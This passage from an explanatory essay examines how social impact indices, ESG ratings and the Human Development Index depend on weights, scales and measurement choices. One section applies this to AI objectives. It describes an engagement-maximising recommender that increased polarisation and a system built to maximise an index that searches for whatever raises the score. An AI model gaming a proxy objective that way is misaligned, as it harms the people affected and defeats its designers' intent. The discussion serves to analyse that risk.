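# What disagreement among social impact indices implies for AI systems told to maximise social welfare

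## How social benefit is turned into one number

A social impact index is a single number that expresses how much good a company, project or policy does. Investors use these indices to pick shares, donors use them to pick charities, and governments use them to compare themselves with other governments. Many are composite indices, which combine several indicators after rescaling and weighting them. An indicator is a measured quantity that stands for something people care about, as staff turnover might stand for labour practices. The usual manual for building composite indices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 composite indices.

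One number is easier to read than twenty, and newspapers will print a ranking when they would ignore a table of statistics. But statisticians have never agreed that combining indicators into one number is legitimate. The Handbook quotes a description of two camps. Aggregators think a single number can capture something real, while non-aggregators would publish only the separate indicators because they regard the weighting as arbitrary. The Handbook does not settle the dispute, and it concedes that building an index depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules.

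### Building an index

Suppose a funder can afford one of two programmes in a poor district, and wants an index to choose between them. (The numbers here are invented.)

The funder first chooses health and income as the attributes, the things that are supposed to count. The Handbook advises deciding what is worth measuring before looking at what data exist, though scarce data often force a compromise. Nobody can measure health directly, so the funder uses the share of children vaccinated as an indicator. For income, the indicator is the monthly rise in household earnings. Either indicator can diverge from the attribute it stands for. The Handbook gives the example of a country that lacks figures on how many employees use a computer and instead counts those who have access to one.

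Percentages and dollars cannot be added, so the next job is to put both on one scale. A common method, min-max rescaling, subtracts the lowest value in the comparison and divides by the range:

x = (raw value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The worst performer on each measure then gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose vaccination rates range from 40% to 90% across all the programmes the funder has looked at, and income gains range from $0 to $50. Programme A reaches 85% of children and raises income by $20, so it scores 0.9 on health and 0.4 on income. Programme B reaches 65% and raises income by $35, so it scores 0.5 on health and 0.7 on income.

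What remains is to weight the scores and add them up:

I = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the rescaled score on attribute i, wᵢ is the weight of that attribute, and the weights sum to 1. If health has weight w, income has weight 1 − w, and the two programmes come out as follows:

I(A) = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

I(B) = 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

A is ahead when 0.7w is greater than 0.3, so the weight on health, w, must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that, B is ahead. With equal weights, A wins by 0.65 to 0.60, but with a weight of 0.4 on health, B wins by 0.62 to 0.60. The ranking changes even though the same children have been vaccinated and the same households have the same money.

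The Handbook describes several procedures for choosing w. Some extract weights from statistical patterns in the data, some rely on opinion polls, and one gives each expert a fixed number of points to distribute among the indicators. It concludes that weights are "essentially value judgements" whichever procedure the builder uses. This includes the equal weights used in most composite indices, which in this example give the money to A. Equal weights on indicators can also produce unequal weights on attributes. If the funder had used two health indicators and one for income, health would have counted for two thirds of the total.

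Gross domestic product is also a weighted sum, but its weights reflect the relative prices of goods and services, and economists have spent decades on the theory behind them. Social impact indices can't get their weights this way, because no market trades a child's vaccination against a rise in someone else's wages.

Rescaling also affects how much an attribute counts, but less visibly. Suppose a third programme that raises income by $100 joins the comparison. The top of the income scale doubles, so A's income score drops to 0.2 and B's to 0.35. With health still weighted at 0.4, A now beats B by 0.48 to 0.41. B was ahead before, and neither the weights nor the effects of A and B have changed. The Handbook warns that extreme values can distort min-max scores in this way. The weights set a rate of exchange between the distance from worst to best on one scale and the same distance on the other,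 and the third programme stretched the income scale. A weight of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that health is worth 40% of what matters.

### Three ways for two assessors to disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) identifies three sources of disagreement among company ratings. Scope divergence means that two indices include different attributes. Measurement divergence means that they measure the same attribute differently. Weight divergence means that they give the same attributes different importance. Any one of these alone can reverse the funder's decision, as the table shows for four assessors of programmes A and B.

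| Assessor's method | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and income, equal weights | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| Scope: adds schooling (A 0.2, B 0.8), equal weights on all three | 0.50 | 0.67 | B |
| Measurement: judges health by days lost to illness (A 0.6, B 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| Weight: gives health 0.4 and income 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | B |

Berg and his co-authors illustrate measurement divergence with labour practices, which one rating agency might judge by workforce turnover and another by the number of labour cases brought against the firm. In their 2020 draft, they add that some indicators record policies, such as whether a code of conduct exists, while others record outcomes, such as how often incidents occur. A company with an excellent code and frequent incidents will score well with an agency that measures policies and badly with one that measures outcomes,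 even though both have reported correctly.

These categories overlap somewhat. Leaving schooling out is arithmetically the same as giving it a weight of zero, and adding it shrinks the weights of health and income, so the second row of the table also contains some weight divergence. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Two assessors who disagree only about weights can swap them and recompute in a minute, but they can't do that for schooling if one of them never collected the data. If they measure health differently, they may not notice that they disagree, since both reports have a column headed "health". The example above uses mostly differences in weights because they make the arithmetic simple, but Berg and colleagues find that differences in measurement cause most of the disagreement among company ratings.

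### Three numbers that direct money

An ESG rating scores a company on its environmental, social and governance performance. Rating agencies sell these scores to investors, who use them to screen companies much as they use credit ratings to screen borrowers.

A social return on investment (SROI) ratio is the estimated money value of a project's social outcomes divided by its cost. In *Calculating the SROI and testing assumptions*, the National Indigenous Australians Agency divides a youth programme's $7.8 million of projected benefits by the $1.4 million invested, which gives about 5.6, and rounds this to a ratio of 6:1.

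A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that a project is said to have avoided or removed. The number of tonnes credited depends on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

This section compares ESG ratings, carbon credits and social return ratios because people use all three to direct money, and outsiders have been able to check all three, more or less well, against other assessments. By 2020 more than 3,000 investors, with over $100 trillion between them, had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account, according to Berg and colleagues. Since 2 July 2026 EU law has generally allowed only regulated providers to issue ESG ratings in the Union, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, published by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The primary market in carbon credits is much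 smaller, at about $1.4 billion in 2025 according to MSCI's *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025*. Social return ratios are mostly used in arguments over whether a particular grant is worth making.

The checks also vary in quality. The ESG check is direct, since six agencies rated the same 924 companies, and the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For carbon credits, Carbon Market Watch's *Rating the raters* compares four agencies that grade credits issued by other bodies. One project in the comparison, which aims to prevent deforestation in the Amazon, received Tier 1 from Sylvera, a C from BeZero and a D from Calyx, according to Trellis, in *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*. The evidence on social return ratios is weaker. A review for the British government, *Rapid evidence assessment of valuation methods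 for civil society*, found that social return studies and cost-benefit analyses produced diverse estimates of benefit. But the studies covered many kinds of service, so some of the spread must reflect real differences between services, and it does not show that two analysts valuing the same project got different answers.

The three numbers also rely on weights to different degrees. A social return ratio uses the same weighted sum, with money values as the weights, and divides it by cost. A carbon credit hardly needs weights because it counts one thing in one unit. If assessors still disagree about carbon, differences over values are unlikely to fully explain why they disagree about companies.

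### From an index to an objective

Economists have a more general version of the same device, called a social welfare function. It ranks every possible state of society by giving each one a score, and the state with the highest score is by definition the one to choose. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a paper on what goals AI systems should have and whose goals those should be, describes the two best-known forms. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's wellbeing with equal weight, while a Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the wellbeing of the person who is worst off.

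Suppose the funder's four numbers now measure the wellbeing of two people. A leaves one person at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, while B leaves them at 0.5 and 0.7. The utilitarian rule ranks A higher because its total is 1.3, compared with 1.2 for B. The Rawlsian rule ranks B higher because its worst-off person has 0.5, compared with 0.4 under A. Since the two rules rank A and B differently on identical data, agreeing to "maximise social welfare" settles little until someone says which function is meant.

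Korinek and Balwit are wary of having AI systems maximise a social welfare function, though they see why the idea appeals to developers. Developers already train AI systems by maximising a function, and a social welfare function looks like the right one to use. But the functions in common use score only outcomes, so they may miss duties and prohibitions that people think matter in themselves. A bad welfare function will do social harm even if whoever imposes it means well. Any such function also assumes that society has a complete ranking of the options, which it often lacks. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majority voting can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under some modest conditions, the only way to combine individual rankings without this sort of problem is to let one person decide everything.

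Korinek and Balwit respond with a weaker requirement. People can rank many options even when they cannot rank all of them, and an AI system is socially aligned, on their definition, if it respects this partial ordering. The funder can also rank some programmes without choosing a weight. A programme that scored 0.4 on health and 0.3 on income would lose to both A and B at every possible weight, so the funder could reject it without settling the value of health. Only the choice between A and B depends on w. How much the disagreement among indices matters therefore depends on how often real decisions resemble the choice between A and B, rather than a choice between one of them and a programme that is worse on both health and income.

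An AI system that receives a composite index as its goal has what AI researchers call a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer who builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network and is dismayed when it also increases political polarisation. That goal was too narrow. A social impact index is meant to be broader, which is a real advantage, but someone still has to choose its attributes, indicators and weights. Korinek and Balwit observe that a perfect altruist in charge of an AI system would solve the problem of social goals, provided they read society's preferences correctly. If they read them wrongly, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator", just as a developer who sets w at 0.5 in good faith chooses A for everybody.

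People and machines would also use the number differently. The Handbook presents a composite index as a way to start a discussion. A minister who dislikes a ranking can look up the indicators behind it, dispute the weights or ignore it. A system built to maximise the index has no reason to do any of these things and will search for whatever raises the score, even if experts with data and time cannot agree on what the score should be.

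Applying findings about impact indices to AI is an inference, and it could fail in several ways. Berg and colleagues write about investors and companies, while Korinek and Balwit write about AI goals and do not discuss impact indices. Raters might disagree because corporate disclosure is patchy, which better data could fix, rather than because of anything inherent in adding up social goods. The best evidence on this question comes from the ESG ratings, where six agencies scored the same companies and opened their indicators to researchers. An AI system might also never receive a formula. Korinek and Balwit mention methods by which a system infers what people want from their behaviour, and a system that takes instructions in ordinary language could be told to "do the most good" without any weights, although it would still have to choose between options somehow. Most of the choices such a system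 faces might also come out the same under any sensible index.

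## Why ESG ratings of the same company disagree

ESG ratings of the same company disagree mainly because agencies differ in what they assess and how they measure it. Berg and colleagues split the disagreement among six ESG ratings into differences in scope, measurement and weights. Differences in weights, such as one agency giving more weight to carbon and another to labour, accounted for about 6% of the disagreement.

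### How far apart the ratings are

The six agencies were KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. The ratings are from 2014, the year when the most companies, 924, had scores from all six. Berg and his co-authors rescaled each agency's ratings to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that a score of 1.5 is equally far above average whichever agency gave it.

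The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean that the ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 that they are unrelated. Agencies agreed about as well on the environmental part alone (0.53), less on the social part (0.42) and least on governance (0.30), even though much of governance is public record. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures the reliability of a whole panel of raters, was 0.55. By convention, researchers need an alpha of at least 0.667 to draw even tentative conclusions. A company could be in Sustainalytics' top tenth and still be rated below average by another agency.

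Credit ratings from different agencies agree much more closely than ESG ratings do. Berg and colleagues calculated a correlation of about 0.99 between credit ratings, but the figure is only illustrative because they used data published in 1998 and converted letter grades into whole numbers. *Peer Groups Matter* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* comparison in which one credit rating explains 82% of the variation in another, while one ESG rating explains 13%. Those percentages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.91 and 0.36.

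Credit raters have an easier job than ESG raters. Creditworthiness means the probability of default, and a company eventually defaults or doesn't, so an agency can check its ratings against the outcome. Credit raters also use financial reports, which accountants have had a century to standardise. ESG ratings have no single outcome to check against, so in 2025 Berg expected them to keep disagreeing.

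The ratings still overlap far more than they would by chance. Fifteen companies were in the top fifth of all six rankings and 23 were in the bottom fifth of all six. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number in each group would be about 0.06. All six agencies rated Heineken and the Bank of Nova Scotia highly, but they disagreed widely about Intel and Barrick Gold. Neither industry nor region explained which companies the agencies disagreed about, but Berg and colleagues found more disagreement near the top of the rankings, where a fund looking for leaders would choose.

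### How to take a rating apart

The agencies gave Berg and colleagues the 709 indicators behind their ratings, ranging from 38 at Moody's to 282 at Refinitiv. Each agency organises its indicators differently, so the researchers sorted them into a common list of categories. They created a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same attribute. The water category, for instance, holds eleven indicators, including Refinitiv's separate ones for water use, recycling and discharge and Moody's single "Water" score. An indicator that only one agency used got its own category. This produced 64 categories, and all six agencies cover only ten of them.

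An agency's category score for a company is the plain average of that agency's indicators in the category. If C is the score and the I's are the n indicators, then:

C = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

Next came the weights. Agencies' formulas are intricate, so the researchers estimated weights from the results. For each agency they ran a regression, a procedure that looks for the set of weights that best reproduces the published ratings R from the category scores:

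R ≈ Σ wC, with every w at least 0

Simple weighted sums of category scores explained 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and between 90% and 99% of the variation in the other five raters' ratings. Neural networks, which can fit more complicated formulas, did clearly better only for MSCI, whose weights vary by industry.

The estimated weights differed a great deal between agencies. KLD put most weight on climate risk management, product safety and executive pay, while the top three for Moody's were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. The remaining step was to find out how much these differences affect the ratings.

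For any company, take the gap between the ratings from agency 1 and agency 2 and split it into three parts:

R₁ − R₂ = scope + measurement + weight

scope = Σ w₁C₁ (categories only agency 1 covers) − Σ w₂C₂ (categories only agency 2 covers)

measurement = Σ w\*(C₁ − C₂) (shared categories)

weight = Σ [(w₁ − w\*)C₁ − (w₂ − w\*)C₂] (shared categories)

Here w\* is a compromise set of weights that the researchers estimated by fitting both agencies' ratings at once. If both agencies use w\*, any gap that remains in the shared categories must come from different category scores. The weight term is the remaining difference between the ratings.

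Refinitiv rated the mining company Barrick Gold at 0.52, above average, while KLD rated it at −1.10. Under the estimated formulas, the gap was 1.60, of which 0.41 came from scope, 0.77 from measurement and 0.42 from weight. Refinitiv gave credit for resource efficiency and the board of directors, which KLD didn't cover. The two agencies also weighted biodiversity and toxic spills differently. The largest single item was executive pay, which both agencies covered but KLD scored much lower, and it made up about a third of the gap.

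Berg and colleagues extended the analysis from one company to all 924 by using the variance of the gap, which measures how much the gap between the two ratings varies from company to company. The three terms add up to the gap, so each can be assigned a share of its variance. A share can be negative when a term tends to narrow the gap.

| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
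| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

KLD and MSCI depart furthest from the average because MSCI owns KLD. The two therefore probably draw on much the same data, and they differ mainly in what they cover. Other agencies' category scores correlated very weakly with KLD's, with average correlations between 0.12 and 0.21.

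Measurement was the largest source of disagreement on average because agencies that cover the same category often score it very differently. The average correlation between their scores was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. It was only 0.59 even for whether the chief executive also chairs the board, which anyone can look up. On responsible marketing, KLD and Sustainalytics had a correlation of −0.5, so companies that one rated highly tended to get low scores from the other.

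### What aligning the weights would achieve

On the common scale, the variance of the gap between two ratings is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. At r = 0.54, the variance is 0.92. If all six agencies agreed on weights, it would fall by 6% to about 0.86, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.57.

This arithmetic is rough, since changing the weights also changes how spread out the ratings are, but it probably isn't too pessimistic. In their 2020 draft, Berg and colleagues rebuilt the ratings with the same scope and weights for every agency. The arithmetic above, with 44% of the variance removed, would predict a correlation of 0.74. The average correlation between the rebuilt ratings was 0.63, after a correction for their narrower spread, and most of the improvement came from using the same scope. Agencies that agreed completely on scope and weights would still give many companies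 quite different ratings.

### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence follows a pattern. An agency that gives a company a good score in one category tends to give it good scores in the others. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and Berg and colleagues call it the rater effect.

They estimated its size by predicting category scores from progressively more information. The company's identity alone explained 22% of the variation, and adding which agency was scoring that company raised this to 38%. Because a company may do better in some categories than in others, they also ran the comparison after allowing for each company's record in each category. The agency's overall view of the company still added 15 percentage points, raising the share explained from 47% to 62%.

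The researchers don't know why one agency may score a company high or low in every category when another doesn't. Agencies tend to assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so an analyst who likes a company may mark it up in every category. S&P Global told the researchers about a possible cause that doesn't involve bias, which is that some agencies won't give a good score on any question a company leaves blank, whatever its real performance. A company that leaves many questions blank would then score badly in every category with those agencies and normally with others.

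Averaging several agencies' ratings helps less than it seems to. Averaging works well when errors are independent, because they cancel out. If an agency is wrong about a company in the same direction in twenty categories, its twenty scores contain much less information than twenty independent ones.

The rater effect may also help to explain why weights matter so little. If an agency gives a company 0.8 on everything, the company's rating is 0.8 under any weights. Weights only matter when a company is good at some things and bad at others, as programmes A and B were in the funder's choice. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories reproduced 75% of the variation in ratings, and weights contributed an average of 3% to disagreements with other agencies. At KLD, a tenth of the categories reproduced 23% of the variation, and weights contributed an average of 10%. Moody's doesn't fit this pattern,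 with 21% and 5%, so the rater effect can only be part of the explanation. Some evidence also points the other way. Billio, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the ESG Ratings*, studied four agencies in Europe and found that the environmental, social and governance scores were only weakly correlated, so the weights on those three parts could matter more.

If this explanation is even partly right, the 6% depends on how the agencies currently score companies. Better measurement would reveal more of the real trade-offs between categories, so disagreements about weights would affect the ratings more.

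### How solid the 56, 38 and 6 are

The split between scope and measurement depends on how broad the categories are. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all the disagreement would have counted as scope. With broader categories, more of it counts as measurement. When they repeated the analysis with 26 categories drawn up for investors by an outside body, the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, measurement's share of the disagreement rose to 60%. A different statistical method made scope as important as measurement. Differences in weights contributed little in both checks.

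The shares attributed to scope and measurement also differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, from 2019, Berg and colleagues covered five agencies, not including MSCI, and attributed 53% of the divergence to measurement, 44% to scope and 3% to weights. Averaging the ten pairs of those same agencies in the published table gives about 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weights. Both the data and the method changed between versions. It seems safest to say that measurement and scope both account for large shares of the divergence, that measurement's share is usually larger, and that weights account for about a tenth or less.

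A more awkward problem is that scope and weight overlap. If both are disagreements about what matters, they together make up 44% of the total, and the common view that ratings differ because agencies disagree about what matters is nearly half right. Separating scope from weight makes sense for reconciling two ratings, but it makes less sense for working out how much of the disagreement comes from values, since an agency that ignores lobbying has made a judgement about whether lobbying matters.

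The boundary between scope and weighting is also blurred by MSCI, which scores how relevant each issue is to each company. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that these "exposure scores" work as company-specific weights, but the decomposition treats them as scope because no other agency has anything like them. Some of the 38% attributed to scope is therefore weighting, and the 6% attributed to weighting is too low.

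Measurement divergence isn't purely factual either. The 2020 draft gives the example of gender equality, which an agency can measure by the share of women on the board or by the pay gap across the workforce. Both numbers may be accurate, but choosing between them means deciding whether to look for equality at the top or throughout the company. That seems much more like a value judgement than a dispute about data.

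The simple formulas fit so well that assuming each agency uses one set of weights for every industry looks less problematic. The decomposition still doesn't separate out an industry effect that Kim and colleagues identify. Most agencies grade companies relative to their industry peers, but they define the peers differently. Refinitiv classifies British American Tobacco under food and beverages, while MSCI and S&P classify it under tobacco. Even their tobacco groups differed in 2014, when S&P's had nine companies and MSCI's had 36. This is the rescaling problem from the funder's example, in which adding a third programme to the comparison reversed the order of the other two.

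Kim and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by simulation, using metrics for which Refinitiv and S&P both supplied raw figures. When measurement differences were minimal, peer groups and industry labels produced about 30% of the simulated disagreement over whole industries. When measurement differences were large, their effect was about twice that of peer groups and industry labels. The industry effect is smaller for individual companies, where agencies' differing views of industries explain just under 5% of the variation in scores. Berg and colleagues' category scores include any industry adjustments the agencies made to their indicators, so two agencies that agree on every fact about a company can still appear to measure it differently. Part of the industry effect is therefore probably included in the 56% of disagreement that Berg and colleagues attribute to measurement.

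Finally, the agencies may not all be trying to measure the same thing. MSCI (2026) says its ratings are meant to measure a company's resilience to financially material environmental, social and governance risks, and it presents their low correlation with other agencies' ratings as a sign of a distinctive method. Risk to a company differs from the harm it does, since a factory might pollute a river without risking its profits. Aberdeen Investments notes in *Judgement matters when ESG ratings clash* (2026) that it isn't always clear which of the two an ESG score measures.

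Some of the disagreement arises because raters are answering different questions, which limits what ESG ratings can show about measures of social benefit. This is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Without MSCI, the average correlation in the 2019 version was 0.61, higher than 0.54 but still well below the figure for credit ratings.

### Whether time and better data have helped

The 2014 data are old, but Berg and colleagues reran the decomposition on 2017 ratings, excluding KLD, and again found that measurement was the largest source of disagreement. Since then, Moody's has closed its ESG scoring business and now uses MSCI's ratings, according to *Rate the Raters* (2025), a review of the agencies by the consultancy ERM. Two of the six sets of ratings have therefore become one, which makes the agencies appear to agree more even though they haven't resolved their differences.

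Disagreement seems to have changed little over time. In *ESG Rating Disagreement and the Size of the Investable Universe*, Lohmann, Möllenhoff and Lehner (2026) compared six providers' ratings of listed American companies from 2003 to 2022. Four of the providers were among the original six. Correlations between providers stayed low and varied only within narrow bands. In every year, at least half of the companies had both a favourable and an unfavourable rating.

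They also calculated how many companies remain when an investor requires the providers to agree. Requiring two providers to place a company above the median leaves about a third of the candidates, and requiring all six leaves barely 10%. Perfect agreement would leave half in either case, and pure chance would leave less than 2% with six providers, so the ratings again contain some common information, though not much. The International Capital Market Association, in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (2026), still describes low correlation across providers as typical.

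Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about their environmental and social record. If agencies disagreed because companies told them too little, more disclosure should have reduced the disagreement. Disagreement also grew when rules forced companies to disclose, which makes it harder to argue that companies that agencies already disagree about choose to publish more.

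Kim and colleagues, however, found more industry-level disagreement about private firms and others that disclose little. These results may be compatible if disclosure replaces one source of disagreement with another. An agency with little information about a company relies on its view of the industry, and agencies' views differ. When agencies have plenty of information, they have more to interpret and no agreed rule for interpreting it.

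What companies disclose matters as well as how much. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* collected more than 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products. According to Electronics Watch's *The limitations of ESG data* (2025), two thirds of the metrics rely on companies' own reports of their policies and activities, and the share is over 80% for labour and human rights. Agencies that all relied on such reports could agree closely about what companies say they do, but their agreement would be poor evidence about what happens to the workers.

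### What disagreement does to the companies

Berg and colleagues argue that divergent ratings weaken a company's incentive to improve. A manager who cuts emissions can't be confident that the agencies will notice or that investors will reward the company, so it may invest too little. They also warn that an executive whose pay depends on one agency's rating might raise that score while neglecting important matters the agency overlooks. They reached both predictions by reasoning and can't test them with their data on ratings.

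*Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (2026) models investment funds that compete for customers. In this model, the more the rating agencies disagree about what should raise a score, the less a fund gains from improving what every agency rewards, and the more it gains from improving what only one of them rewards.

Suppose the correlation between two agencies' ratings is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is a simplification. With a correlation of 0.99, as for credit ratings, effort aimed at one agency's peculiarities raises its score by only 7% as much as the same effort in the common direction. With a correlation of 0.54, as for ESG ratings, the figure is 55%, and the effort lowers the other agency's score. At that correlation, an executive who answers to a single agency will prefer the peculiar improvement if it costs half as much as a real improvement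 in the common direction.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) found that after a rating downgrade, companies' shares returned 2.37% less than expected over a year, which gives managers some reason to care about ratings. Yet rating changes had no significant effect on capital spending, and companies adjusted their practices only in governance. This fits the claim that ratings give weak incentives, but it doesn't show that disagreement is the reason. One way to test this would be to compare companies on which the agencies agree with companies on which they don't.

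*ESG Rating Disagreement and Corporate Total Factor Productivity* (2024) cites three studies in which disagreement encouraged green innovation. It also cites work linking disagreement to greater market pressure on managers and more manipulation of reported earnings. Pressure could plausibly produce both the innovation and the manipulation, in which case the effect of disagreement would depend on which is easier for the company.

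*ESG Ratings Management* gives more direct support to the worry that companies will hit the target without improving. It studied companies that can engage with an agency while being rated, and found that they reported better performance on criteria once the agency gave those criteria more emphasis. The effect was stronger where investors and customers cared about ESG. The study found no evidence that the better reports predicted real change in behaviour, and concluded that the improvements were cosmetic.

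In that case, one agency's change of emphasis was enough to change what companies reported. Berg and colleagues' 6% measures how much of the disagreement between ratings of companies as they stood in 2014 came from different weights. We can infer little from it about how companies would respond if the weights changed. Weights could account for a small share of past disagreement and still have a large effect on anyone trying to raise the score.

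## What weights do, and the trade-offs they hide

Anyone trying to raise a composite index has to choose which attribute to improve, and the weights determine which choice raises it most. The ratio between two weights fixes how much of one attribute makes up for a loss in another.

The funder's scales span 50 percentage points of vaccination and $50 of monthly income, so one percentage point adds 0.02 to the health score and one dollar adds 0.02 to the income score. With equal weights, a percentage point is worth exactly $1 a month. For other weights and scales:

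price of a percentage point = (weight on health / weight on income) × (income range / vaccination range)

With weights of 0.4 on health and 0.6 on income, the price is about $0.67. Programme A vaccinates 20 percentage points more children than B but raises income by $15 less, so choosing A costs $0.75 per percentage point. The ranking flips at a health weight of 3/7 because the price there is also $0.75. Few people have a view on whether health deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.5, but more are likely to have one on whether vaccinating another child in every hundred is worth 75 cents a month per household.

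### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index (HDI) is a yearly score that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) gives countries for life expectancy, education and income per head. The three have had equal weight since the index began in 1990. Until 2009, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled scores. In 2010 it switched to the geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product:

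HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3)

The health score is H = (L − 20) / (83.2 − 20), where L is life expectancy in years. The income score is Y = ln(G/163) / ln(108,211/163), where G is income per head in dollars. The logarithm, ln, makes an extra dollar count for less as a country gets richer. The numbers in both formulas are the minimums and maximums that UNDP chose in 2010. E is the education score.

In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then head of research at the World Bank, asked how much extra income a country would need to keep its HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. By his account, UNDP's reports had never discussed these trade-offs explicitly.

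The product stays the same if Y rises by the same percentage as H falls. Losing a year lowers H by a fraction 1/(L − 20). For small changes, an extra dollar raises Y by a fraction 1/(G × ln(G/163)). The number of dollars that offsets one year is therefore:

price of a year = G × ln(G/163) / (L − 20)

Education and both maximums cancel out of the formula. Zimbabwe had an income of about $176 per head and a life expectancy of 47, so the value of an extra year of life comes to 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about 50 cents. Ravallion puts it at $0.51, less than 0.3% of the country's average income. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year and raised income by 52 cents per person per year would have counted as progress in human development.

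The price was $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. It was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

Under an arithmetic mean with the same minimums and maximums, a year of life would have been worth about 10% of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. The geometric mean multiplies that value by Y/H, the ratio of the income score to the health score. In rich countries the two scores are close, so the value stays near 10% of income. Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.01 and its health score about 0.43, so the value there fell by a factor of about 36. Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. By this formula, the eight exceptions should be countries that scored better on income than on health.

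According to a post on the World Bank's blog, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, through longer lives alone. By the formula above, about $60 more income per person would have had the same effect.

The new index lowered the value placed on longevity but valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return, according to Ravallion (2012) in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. The declared weights were one third each before and after the change, and he doubted that most users would notice the lower value on longevity.

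### Whether the price is wrong

Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI against this criticism, arguing that the trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that calculating money values for them was incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodriguez also faulted the old index for its constant trade-offs. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if constant trade-offs are a defect, then trade-offs matter and those in the new index need checking.

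Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, a discussion paper for UNDP, makes a better case for the new formula. The economist Sudhir Anand had argued that a year of life should count equally for rich and poor. Fleurbaey replies that anyone would rather live an extra year with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's, so the year should add more to Italy's score. This doesn't mean that saving lives in Italy matters more, because a country's HDI works like one person's wellbeing, and a separate social welfare function has to set how much each country's gains count. If that function gives enough priority to the worst off, a smaller gain in Zimbabwe can still come first. Fleurbaey adds that UNDP publishes the list of national scores without any such function, which invites readers to treat the list itself as a social welfare function.

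This seems right, and it justifies some gap between the two countries, but it doesn't justify 52 cents, because the trade-off inside Zimbabwe is between Zimbabweans' own years of life and their incomes. Giving their country priority over Italy leaves that rate unchanged.

Ravallion proposed a different formula, developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings. So a builder who adjusts a formula until the ranking looks right can still end up with trade-offs that nobody would defend.

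### Scales, zeros and very low scores

UNDP could have changed the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe without changing the weights or the formula. If it had set the minimum income at $100 instead of $163, the price would have been about $3.70, seven times as high. The price was so low because Zimbabwe's income was only just above the minimum. Ravallion likewise found that different minimums and maximums would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new formula.

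In an index that adds its scores, the trade-offs depend on the width of each scale but not on where it starts. When the third programme widened the funder's income scale from $50 to $100, the amount of income treated as equal to one percentage point of vaccination doubled from $0.67 to $1.33, even though the weights stayed at 0.4 and 0.6. In an index that multiplies its scores, the trade-offs depend on the starting point instead. In both cases, whoever picks the minimum and maximum also sets the exchange rates between outcomes, though this choice is usually presented as data processing.

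An index builder can avoid min-max scales by dividing each indicator by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. But then the exchange rates between indicators change whenever the spread of the data changes, so scores from different years are no longer comparable.

Adding and multiplying also treat a very low score differently. Take two invented countries:

| Country | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
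|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uneven | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Under addition, strong health and education make up for the low income score. Under multiplication they don't, because the low score shrinks everything else. Fleurbaey defends multiplication as a preference for balanced development, which penalises a government that grows rich on natural resources and neglects clinics and schools. He shows that both versions belong to one family:

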